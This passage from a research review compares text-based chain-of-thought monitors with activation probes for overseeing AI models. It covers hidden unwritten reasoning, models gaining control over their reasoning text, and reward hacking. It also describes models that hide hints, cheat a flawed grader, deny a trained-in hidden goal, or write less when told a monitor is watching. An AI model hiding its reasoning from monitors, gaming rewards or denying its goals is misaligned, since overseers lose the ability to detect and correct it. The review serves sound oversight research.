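| Hints, Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 9.0% | 0.586 |
| Hints, Gemma 2 9B | 29.9% | 2.0% | 0.574 |
| Multiplication, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 7.9% | 0.587 |
| Multiplication, Qwen3-8B | 7.9% | 23.6% | 0.590 |
| Multiplication, Gemma 2 9B | 6.0% | 15.8% | 0.759 |

The scores look worse than the raw agreement. Qwen3-8B scored 0.586 on the hint questions, although its text and activations agreed in about 81 per cent of cases. In most of those cases, the model neither used the hint nor claimed to. Text and activations agreed much less often in the few cases where it did use the hint, and the score is an average that gives both groups equal weight. The probes also make mistakes, with an accuracy of 83 to 91 per cent on new examples, so even a model whose text matched its activations perfectly would lose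 points.

Only the hint questions measure an omission of the kind Baker and colleagues worried about. When the probe indicated that the hint had an influence, Llama's reasoning acknowledged it in 28.6 per cent of cases and Gemma's in 23.1 per cent. In the two-step questions, the text usually included a middle step that the probe could not find, perhaps because the model did not use it or because the probe missed it. In Llama's multiplications, the activations suggested that the model used the partial products, but its text got their sum wrong.

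Hong and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for correct answers and agreement with the probe. The best training method for each model and task raised the score by a quarter on average. For the hints and the two-step questions, the models mostly changed what they reported, while for multiplication they began to use the steps they wrote down. This reward encourages disclosure, whereas Baker and colleagues' penalty discouraged it, but it also makes the probe part of the training target. A model could raise its reward by changing its activations until the probe no longer detected the hint, and leaving the hint out of its reasoning would then count as agreement. To rule this out, a developer would need a second test of the hint's influence that isn't used in training, such as running the question again without the hint.

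## How much reasoning models can do without writing it

A model can leave a step out of its reasoning text only if it can take that step without writing it. This limit on hidden reasoning is the strongest argument for relying on outputs. If a model has to write out long reasoning, an overseer who reads the text has a good chance of seeing it.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

In a standard model, information moves only upwards through the layers. The state at layer 10 can draw on layer 9 at its own position and at every earlier one, but never on layer 60 at any position. Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next run. Without writing a token, a chain of dependent steps can't use more layers than the model has, however long the context is.

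Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each step of a calculation depends on the one before it and takes four layers. The model can do at most 20 steps in a row before it has to write something. A calculation with 200 of these steps would need ten stretches of 20, so the model would have to write down at least nine intermediate results, each containing whatever the rest of the calculation needs.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak says that researchers ten years ago expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, which would leave overseers with only behaviour to judge. Instead, the transformer, the standard design for language models, forces models to put reasoning into readable language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the position paper that Korbak and many others published in July 2025, recommended using this opportunity but warned that it may be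 fragile. Emmons and colleagues tested the idea the same month in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Anwar and colleagues summarise the result as showing that tasks that require written reasoning are easier to monitor through that reasoning.

Other results only partly support the argument. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, as expected if more of the reasoning is in the text. But *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder tasks, even though these should force a model to write more. Both findings can be true, because a harder problem may make a model write out more of its reasoning and also make that reasoning harder for a monitor to follow.

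The argument also covers only the number of dependent steps. A model can do a lot of work in parallel within each layer, and it can recall a result that a person would have to derive. Picking the supplier that the boss prefers takes very few steps, so the argument gives no reason to expect the boss's note to appear in the text. It also doesn't guarantee that the text is readable, since a model could write its intermediate results in a cipher.

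### Whether the written steps do any work

If a model depends on its written steps, changing one of them should change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B. They took questions the model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, put an error into the step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue writing. The error was a changed number or operation in maths problems, and a verbal error in other questions, such as a confident statement that a wrong option is correct.

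| Benchmark | Gemma's ordinary accuracy | Inserted error led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed the error more often on harder tasks. The same pattern held within MMLU, where every question has four options and the researchers used the same kinds of error throughout. The rate ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts. Llama-3.1-8B also followed errors more often on harder tasks. In a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, errors led to wrong answers less often on all tasks.

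However, a model can follow an error in its written reasoning without relying on that reasoning to reach an answer. Global facts mostly tests recall, and a model that can't recall a fact may accept whatever is in its text. Arithmetic is better evidence because the text contains numbers that later steps need. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5 per cent of cases, compared with at most 24.2 per cent for verbal errors. On the easier GSM8K problems, changed numbers had slightly less effect than verbal errors (3.9 versus 6.5 per cent). The model seems to read its numbers back from the text when the calculation is hard and to be able to work them out again when it is easy.

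These figures seem to conflict with one of Jia and Mu's main findings, that task difficulty accounts for 98.8 per cent of the variation their statistical analysis explains and the type of error for only 0.8 per cent. On multistep arithmetic, changing the type of error roughly tripled the rate.

Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring has a structural problem. They argue that on easy tasks the model ignores its written reasoning, so a monitor learns nothing from the text, and that on hard tasks errors spread before a monitor can intervene. Neither argument is convincing. After an error in an easy problem, the model still has the question in its context and room to write, so it can redo the step in writing. The text can also describe the model's calculation accurately even if the model didn't need to write it out. On hard tasks, a monitor can read a bad step as soon as the model writes it, which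 may be long before the model acts.

An overseer would also want to know how often the model corrects an error openly ("wait, the problem says 3, not 7") and how often it silently continues as if the step had been right. The study can't establish this because the result depends too much on the judge model's instructions. Among the continuations that didn't follow the error, the share judged silent ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two human annotators mostly read the disputed cases as silent.

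The model's activations gave some indication of how it would respond after researchers inserted an error into one step. Probes on the activations around that step at first predicted the response with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the response labels came from a keyword rule that partly reflected which kind of error had been inserted. When a judge model labelled the responses instead, accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent. Steering the activations along the probes' directions mostly failed to change the response.

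Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also inserted an error and deleted the later steps, but measured the model's confidence in the answer straight away instead of letting it write on. Their measure starts from the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of the best wrong one:

influence = 100 × (margin before − margin after) / |margin before|

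If an error cuts the margin from 4 to 1, that step has an influence of 75. An influence of zero means the error made no difference, and a negative influence means the model became more confident in the right answer.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples each of bracket matching, short logic problems and GSM8K. Each step's influence peaked 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the chain and then dropped sharply, which they interpret as a "reasoning horizon" after which further text contributes little. The drop partly follows from the definition, because they place the horizon at the most influential step. In a typical GSM8K solution, the horizon came at step five of six, and the last step may only restate the result. A monitor would lose little by skipping that step, and the finding is no reason to distrust the first five.

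The two studies' results on school maths seem to conflict, but the studies used different models and designs. Jia and Mu's Gemma model still got the right answer after 96 per cent of the inserted errors, but it was allowed to correct them in writing. Ye and colleagues didn't allow this, and in their experiment an error removed more than 96 per cent of the margin in both Llama and DeepSeek. Together, the results suggest that these models need to write something to solve such problems, even if they can do without any particular step. This supports the sequential-steps argument.

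Gemma's results on the logic problems suggest the opposite. It answered 99.0 per cent of them correctly, but the average influence of its steps was −52.5, meaning that errors in the reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. The written argument therefore didn't produce those answers. On bracket matching, Gemma got every answer wrong, although a probe could read how many brackets were open with 82.0 per cent accuracy. Ye and colleagues see this as information the model holds but fails to use. But the probe's labels came from the written steps, so the probe may have been reading something the text had just stated.

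### How much fits between the written steps

How far an overseer can rely on this argument depends on a model's no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a task it can do without writing any reasoning. If a model can do only trivial tasks this way, any complicated plan has to appear in the text. UK AISI published measurements of this capability in December 2026, and a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

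AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents this as part of a wider decline in several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had already described the same finding in September, when he wrote that Astra can solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning" (quoted in The Stack).

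The minutes are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, and they don't translate directly into a number of steps that each depend on the one before. A student spends much of the 40 minutes trying approaches that fail, copying out expressions and checking them. A model may recognise the right approach at once and do much of the algebra in parallel, so it might need far fewer consecutive steps than the 40 minutes suggests. It also isn't clear whether a model that can do 40 minutes of maths in its activations could do 40 minutes of planning there. In training, models get far more practice at maths, where developers can check answers automatically, than at planning how to deceive a particular company.

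Astra's figure is between six and seven times that of the older models. Human minutes may be a poor unit, but they are equally poor for the older models, so the increase is harder to dismiss. An overseer who assumed that any task taking a person ten minutes would leave a trace in the text would have been right about the earlier models but wrong about Astra.

On a long task, a model could also do a little unwritten planning at each of thousands of tokens. But it can't easily combine these pieces into a long plan, because its lower layers can't use what its upper layers computed at earlier tokens. The model would have to work out those results again or pass them on in writing.

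### Why the unwritten part is growing

Ordinary progress seems to be one reason models are getting better at reasoning without a written chain of thought (no-CoT reasoning). OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reports that no-CoT reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model (the model before any fine-tuning) falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and no-CoT reasoning, and calls on all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

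Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so a correlation across models can't show that lower perplexity itself lets them do more reasoning without writing it. This hardly matters for forecasting, because developers will keep lowering perplexity to make models better at almost everything. The amount of reasoning models can do without writing it will therefore probably keep growing, even if nobody wants it to.

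OpenAI found that some architectural changes also improve no-CoT reasoning. draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. If the 80-layer model in the earlier example ran its middle 40 layers four times, a state would pass through 200 layers before each token. At four layers per step, the model could take at most 50 dependent steps between tokens, up from 20.

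Architectures that reason in vectors, such as Coconut, remove the limit on how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them down. They feed the last layer's vector back in as the next input, so information can return to the first layer without being written as text. The chain of steps can then be as long as the developer allows, and only an internal monitor could follow it.

How readable such vectors are is a separate question. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied it in a model that uses a method called CODI. The training teaches one model to work in two ways. In one, it writes out its steps. In the other, it produces a few vectors and then the answer, and the training pushes its state just before the answer to match the state it reaches after writing. The problems were chains of arithmetic in which each result depends on the one before:

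s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

With inputs of 3, 4 and 7, the first state is 3, the second is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and the third is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves 42. To reach 42 without writing out the steps, the model has to hold the 13 somewhere. Using the logit lens, the researchers found this middle result in all six of the model's vectors, with an average probability between 36 and 71 per cent. The model also used it, since accuracy fell to 3.8 per cent when the researchers stopped the answer position from attending to the vectors and the markers around them.

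An overseer could therefore have followed the reasoning on short problems. In chains of four or more steps, only the last one or two intermediate results were readable. Liang and Pan explain this by how much of the earlier calculation the model has to remember. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 gives 30 for 3, 8 and 13, so the model no longer needs to know which of those numbers it had. Steps like this let it skip the early part of the chain. If the divisor is prime, multiplying by anything other than zero keeps different remainders different, so everything earlier still matters. With prime divisors, the model's accuracy dropped and its intermediate results became hard or impossible to decode.

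Most of the missing steps in this experiment were ones the model skipped or could no longer do, and there is little sign that it did them in a form the tools couldn't read. That is mildly reassuring, but the main model had only three layers and had learned a single kind of problem. A large model trained to reason in vectors might manage long chains of steps, and its vectors might not correspond to single words.

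### Control over the reasoning text

A model may write something down even if it could have worked it out without writing. To leave it out, the model also needs control over what it writes. In March 2026, models' poor control over their reasoning looked like a strong safeguard. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports tests of 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters or avoiding certain keywords. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

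Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly. Larger models did somewhat better, but models' control over their reasoning fell as they reasoned for longer. It also fell during reinforcement learning, by more than tenfold in one small open model trained on maths. These results suggested that the training that makes reasoning models useful also makes it harder for them to disguise their reasoning.

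OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and proposed repeating the test on new models as an early warning. That warning came about six months later, when Narayan wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that AISI had also found Astra to have greater control over what appears in its reasoning.

OpenAI's November study reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. This seems to contradict the March result on reinforcement learning, possibly because the effect depends on what the training rewards. If a model is rewarded only for correct maths, nothing in the training reinforces keeping its reasoning in a requested style, and it may lose the habit. A model trained on a wide range of instructions, or on examples in which another model's reasoning follows them, could learn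 to follow instructions in its own reasoning.

Long reasoning still helps the overseer. According to 凤凰网's summary, AISI found recent models better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still unable to do so reliably over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to do this, so the tests don't measure how often they leave things out unprompted. The same summary includes a more relevant result from OpenAI, whose agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching. An agent might write less for harmless reasons, but the monitor still has less reasoning to check.

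OpenAI describes no-CoT capability and control as imperfect proxies for how well a monitor will do. They measure what a model could hide, and a model with plenty of both may still write everything down. The two matter more together than separately. A model that could plan silently but had no control over its text would tend to reveal the plan. One with perfect control but little no-CoT capability could leave the plan out, but would then struggle to do anything complicated. Since both have risen in the same model, an overseer can no longer rely on weakness in one to offset strength in the other. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

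### Training the text to be informative

The decline isn't necessarily permanent, because developers can also train a model to write more informative reasoning. Penalising reasoning that a monitor dislikes has taught models to hide it, so Anwar and colleagues propose a reward that needs no monitor and no labels. It measures how much a chain of thought reveals about the output that follows it. During training, the model writes 16 chains of thought for the same prompt, each followed by an output. The score for one of those outputs is

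score = log p(output | its own chain) − log (average of p(output | each of the 16 chains))

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.097, so the score is log(0.8 / 0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after each of the 16 chains, the score would be zero, because a reader would learn nothing extra about the output from this particular chain. Averaged over many outputs, the score estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. The researchers divide the score by the length of the output, cap it and add it to the task reward.

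One experiment shows why rewarding a model for reasoning that predicts its answer discourages a certain kind of cheating. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems with a deliberately flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor checked only the reasoning for signs of cheating. Without the extra reward, the model learned to write a plausible solution to a problem about melting snowballs, arrive at 1/2, and then answer −50. With the extra reward, it wrote a similar solution and answered 1/2. That was still wrong, since the correct answer was 1/5, but the monitor could now tell from the reasoning what the answer would be. An answer of −50 could follow any plausible-looking solution, so no chain of thought predicts it better than the others do, and it earns almost nothing from the extra reward.

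In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and colleagues (2026) tried using the reward as a separate stage at the end of training. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose monitorability had not been reduced, the extra stage made it easier for monitors and probes to predict unsafe responses.

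There is no guarantee that the added information will be the kind an overseer wants. Anwar and colleagues split what the reasoning reveals about the output into two parts, all of it given the prompt:

I(output; reasoning) = I(behaviour; reasoning) + I(output; reasoning | behaviour)

Training increases the mutual information between a model's reasoning and its output, but in principle the whole increase could be unrelated to the behaviour the overseer is looking for, such as cheating. For example, the reasoning could reveal the names of the variables in a program but not whether the program cheats. In the extreme case, the model could just copy its output into its reasoning. The researchers didn't see this happen, and in their experiments monitors generally became more accurate as the mutual information rose.

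Another weakness is that the score relies on the model's own probabilities. A chain written in a private code would get the full reward as long as the model could predict the output from it, even if nobody else could read it. The reward therefore makes reasoning informative to others only while the model keeps writing in ordinary language. A developer could have a different model calculate the probabilities, but that would bring back some of the pressure of training against a monitor.

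The reward also depends only on the output, so it would not encourage a well-behaved model to write down a suspicion that it is being tested.

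## Output monitors and internal monitors compared on the same cases

Several studies from 2026 ran output monitors and internal monitors on the same cases to test whether an overseer can find what drives a model's behaviour in its activations when its text leaves this out. Internal monitors usually did slightly better or no better than output monitors, although a difference that is small on average can be larger at the thresholds that developers would use.

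### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison has to test both monitors on the same runs, and it should train both on the same labels. If a probe is trained on 100,000 labelled examples and a text monitor gets only a written instruction, the probe may do better just because it was trained. The text monitor also has to be about as capable as the model whose activations the probe reads. Activations contain a model's own interpretation of its text, so a probe on a very large model benefits from that model's ability to interpret text. A small text classifier could do worse than that probe even if the activations contained no information beyond what was in the text.

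An internal monitor may also succeed only because the activations contain the text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested this with a tool that answers questions from a model's activations. Given the activations of Llama 3.1 8B on short factual prompts, the tool answered 64 per cent of questions correctly. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the prompts got the same score, as did Llama when it saw prompts that another model had been trained to reconstruct from the activations. On these questions, the tool might only have been recovering the prompt from the activations and using it to answer.

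In the same paper, researchers trained one copy of Llama on invented facts about invented people. Tools built on a copy without those facts could not recover any of them from the trained copy's activations. When the researchers instead built the tools on the trained copy and used them on the copy without the facts, the tools produced the invented facts anyway. An overseer could easily mistake such an answer for information held in the monitored model.

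### Original runs and altered copies

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model and monitor type the same and changed only which run the monitor read. They tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 4 12B and Gemma 4 31B with reasoning switched off.

The main task tested sycophancy. Each model read an online post whose author asked whether they had behaved badly, followed by a hint such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The model answered with one letter. The researchers also ran each post without the hint, and kept only the cases where the model gave the hinted answer when it saw the hint. The monitor had to work out whether the hint had changed the answer. This is hard to tell from the transcript, which in either case is a post, a hint and a letter that agrees with the hint.

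The monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on after the model had answered. The researchers then asked whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and the extra weights could use what the model had stored at every layer. To check that such a monitor can read activations, the researchers added a random vector to the model's state in some runs and subtracted it in others. The monitor learned to distinguish the two, even though nothing in the text indicated which had been done.

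They then trained separate monitors on three altered copies of each run. The first copy paraphrased the post. The second kept the words but put the exchange into a single message. The third replayed the exchange exactly, after a notice that it came from an earlier run. The model processed each copy afresh, so its activations differed from the original ones, but the correct label still came from the original run.

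| What the monitor used (AUROC) | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay after a notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own reply, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

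The original run produced the best monitor for every model, but it beat the best altered copy by at most 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The answer margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two letters. If the model gives the hinted letter a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.45, the margin is 0.2 nats, and even a hint with a small effect could have decided the answer. At 0.99 and 0.01, the margin is 4.6 nats, and the model would probably have given the same answer without the hint. Computing the margin requires no training and no access to the middle layers, yet its score was within 0.05 of the best monitor's for all four models. A developer who logged the log-probabilities of the top few tokens would get most of the internal monitor's benefit on this task.

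The margin was less dependable on the other task, where an agent had to accept or reject a code change. The code came with a planted note claiming that a human reviewer had already approved it. The comparison covers only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. For Qwen3-14B, the margin scored 0.56 and the original-run monitor scored 0.94. For Gemma 4 12B, the margin scored 0.82 and the monitor 0.80, a difference that could be due to chance. The best altered copies again scored within about 0.01 of the original.

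The original run helped more where the model's behaviour depended on exact wording. In 13 to 18 per cent of the sycophancy test cases, paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model gave without the hint. Every monitor did worse on these cases, and the margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original-run monitors scored highest for all four models, often by more than on the full test set. This would be expected if the activations reflected how close the model had come to answering differently. But each model had only 126 to 172 such cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

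This experiment shows that running the same model again on nearly the same text recovers most of what the original activations held. It doesn't show that a text monitor would have done as well, because the altered-copy monitors also read activations. The study leaves open how much worse a monitor without access to the weights would do.

### Comparisons with outside readers

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison with text. The researchers began with odd behaviour in real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

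From thousands of such experiments, they built a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It read the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult one of three tools that describe activations. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, the tools changed its AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result held with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

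The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder included the connection for 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. Denamganaï similarly found that different tools produce largely different descriptions of the same activation.

These tools had done well in earlier tests on models with planted secrets. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model to have a secret makes its readings include words with no source in the prompt, as "reward" and "bias" did when Anthropic's model multiplied 17 by 23. In ordinary conversations, the cause is normally in the prompt, which the text monitor already has access to. Internal monitoring is better suited to finding a hidden aim from training, which this study did not test. The researchers still regard their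 result as a bad sign for harder questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a decision.

They also checked whether activation tools suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise think of. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four published cases, including answer thrashing and the unexplained replies in Russian, and asked for five possible causes. The cause the tool had found was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. In these cases, the tool was more useful for choosing between explanations than for coming up with them.

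A monitor can also read the internal states of a different model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Some probes read that model's activations on the question, and others read a different model's. Using the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage on the full test sets. One reason is that the models mostly got the same questions right and wrong. On factual questions, they were both right or both wrong about 80 per cent of the time.

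On the questions where two models differed, each model's own activations predicted its success on factual questions slightly better than the other model's did, typically by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, but gave no advantage in maths. Whether a model can recall a particular fact depends on its own training, so another model's activations can't fully predict it from the question, whereas any capable reader can see how hard a maths problem is. Activations may likewise add most to oversight when the cause of a behaviour lies in one model's training.

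### Why small differences can matter

AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) also compares monitors at thresholds set to allow false alarms on at most 5 per cent of harmless cases. The table shows the share of target cases each monitor caught.

| What the monitor had to detect | Text | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with high stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
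| Requests the model would refuse | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| An agent about to obey a planted instruction | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

For the high-stakes requests, the AUROCs were 0.940, 0.945 and 0.957. The share of cases caught rose from 38 to 64 per cent while AUROC rose by less than 0.02. Oldfield and colleagues' gain of 0.014 could therefore matter more at a strict threshold than it appears to, though their F1 score rose by no more than 0.04. The text monitor for high-stakes requests used only words and phrases, so a language model might have closed much of the gap. The text monitor for refusals also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter model, and the activation monitor still did better.

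A high AUROC can also mislead in the other direction. Another activation monitor for the agent task had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 target cases at the 5 per cent setting. Gao also points out that false alarms accumulate over an agent's steps. At a rate of 5 per cent per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent steps is 40 per cent.

*Telling FIBS* found a similar contrast on agents with a secret side task. Its best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. When each monitor could wrongly flag at most 1 per cent of steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's side-task steps than a text monitor did.

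This comparison favoured the probes in several ways. They had trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts, while the text monitors were language models working from a prompt. The text monitors saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt, but traces of both could remain in the activations that the probes read. Some of the strongest commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The results support using probes, which need little compute, when a monitor can see only actions, but they don't show how probes compare with a capable text monitor that can also read the reasoning and system prompt.

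In a cleaner test from the same paper, the researchers used models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. Two models can give the same denial in the same words, one truthfully and the other falsely, so a monitor that reads only the transcript can do no better than guess. For one model, which steered business customers towards an invented company, the probe separated true from false denials with an AUROC of 0.997.

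However, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the model's denials of its hidden goal when the prompt described the customer as a free user. The model behaved normally in that setting, and the researchers suggest that it may not hold the goal as its own there. Across the eight models, a much simpler measure identified lies about as well as the main probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. This measure uses the scores a model gives to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it answered truthfully. Like the answer margin, these scores come from the model's final step and never appear in the transcript.

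### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task as intended, as OpenAI's model did on its coding tasks. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. Its examples include copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, so the figures cover more than deliberate sabotage of a grader.

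Goodfire found a direction in the model's activations by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples, then built probes to detect it in real runs. It reports that the probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cheating that chain-of-thought monitors miss. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

To understand the direction, Goodfire looked at which internet texts activated it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. This suggests that the direction is related to gaming a measure, but the writer of that passage wasn't cheating. The probe may respond to the subject of cheating as well as to cheating itself, and the title's claim that models "know" goes further than this evidence. A probe that catches some cases a text monitor misses may also miss cases the text monitor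 catches, so a fair comparison would count both kinds of cases, with the two monitors set to the same false alarm rate.

Low cost is not in itself a reason to prefer activations, because a text monitor can also be small and cheap. Goodfire argues that a second language model is too slow and expensive to judge every run, which is true of large judges. But Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a small text model that nearly matched a language-model judge (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.951) at about a ten-thousandth of the cost. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the small model caught 83 per cent of the cheating and the judge caught 71 per cent.

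Internal monitors may also give earlier warning. In Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, probes could often identify a model's final answer to MMLU exam questions near the start of its reasoning, before a monitor reading the text could. The gap was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, where the model seemed to be working out its answer as it wrote. But stopping the model early and making it answer also revealed the answer, and an overseer who can interrupt a run can do this without reading activations.

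### Combining two monitors

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared six methods, some of them language-model monitors, on seven tasks about chains of thought. No method was best on all seven. An overseer may therefore want both output monitors and internal monitors, but the benefit depends on whether the two miss the same cases.

Suppose a text monitor and an internal monitor each miss 20 per cent of bad runs. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If they miss exactly the same runs, both still miss 20 per cent, and the extra monitor has added nothing. In between, for a miss rate m and a correlation ρ between the misses,

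share missed by both = m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 per cent.

False alarms complicate the choice when bad runs are rare. Suppose 100 runs in 100,000 are bad and each monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of good runs:

| When the alarm sounds | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80 | 999 | 7% |
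| Either monitor flags the run, independent errors | 96 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Either monitor flags the run, identical errors | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Both monitors flag the run, independent errors | 64 | 10 | 86% |

Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a run catches 16 more bad runs but adds almost a thousand false alarms. Requiring both monitors to flag it removes nearly all the false alarms but misses more than a third of the bad runs.

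A cascade can do better by using a low-compute monitor on every run and a high-compute monitor only on the runs the first one flags. Suppose the overseer loosens the probe's threshold so that it misses only 5 per cent of bad runs but flags 10 per cent of good ones. The probe then passes 95 bad runs and 9,990 good ones to the text monitor. If the text monitor's errors are independent of the probe's, it catches 76 of the bad runs and raises about 100 false alarms. That is almost as many bad runs as either monitor caught alone, with a tenth of the false alarms, and the text monitor reads only about a tenth of the runs.

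The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes cascades of this kind, but its probes are trained on labels from a language model that reads the text. This is a practical way to get many labels, but the probe may learn to repeat the labeller's mistakes and then miss the same cases as a text monitor. Gao's results show that the benefit of combining text and activations varies, since adding text helped a lot with high-stakes requests and not at all with refusals.

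### Why few tests use degraded output

Internal access should matter most when the output is broken or uninformative, but most of these comparisons use readable transcripts. One reason is that researchers need to know the right answer for each case, which is easiest to establish from text. *Telling FIBS* trained its probes mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, because such statements have the same label for every model. But a good text monitor can also settle any case that a labeller can settle from the transcript.

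Experiments that get their labels by changing the prompt have a different limitation. Oldfield and colleagues restricted answers to one letter so that they could tell when a hint had changed an answer. A single letter is uninformative, but not because any reasoning had broken down or left something out. Karvonen and colleagues ran their models mostly without written reasoning, and selected behaviour whose cause was clear enough to test with a single edit.

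Degraded output is also hard to produce in quantity. Developers rarely release models whose reasoning has become unreadable or misleading, and the best-known demonstration of models learning to hide their reasoning was done inside OpenAI. Comparing the two kinds of monitor is less necessary when the text is visibly broken, because a simple filter can stop the run.

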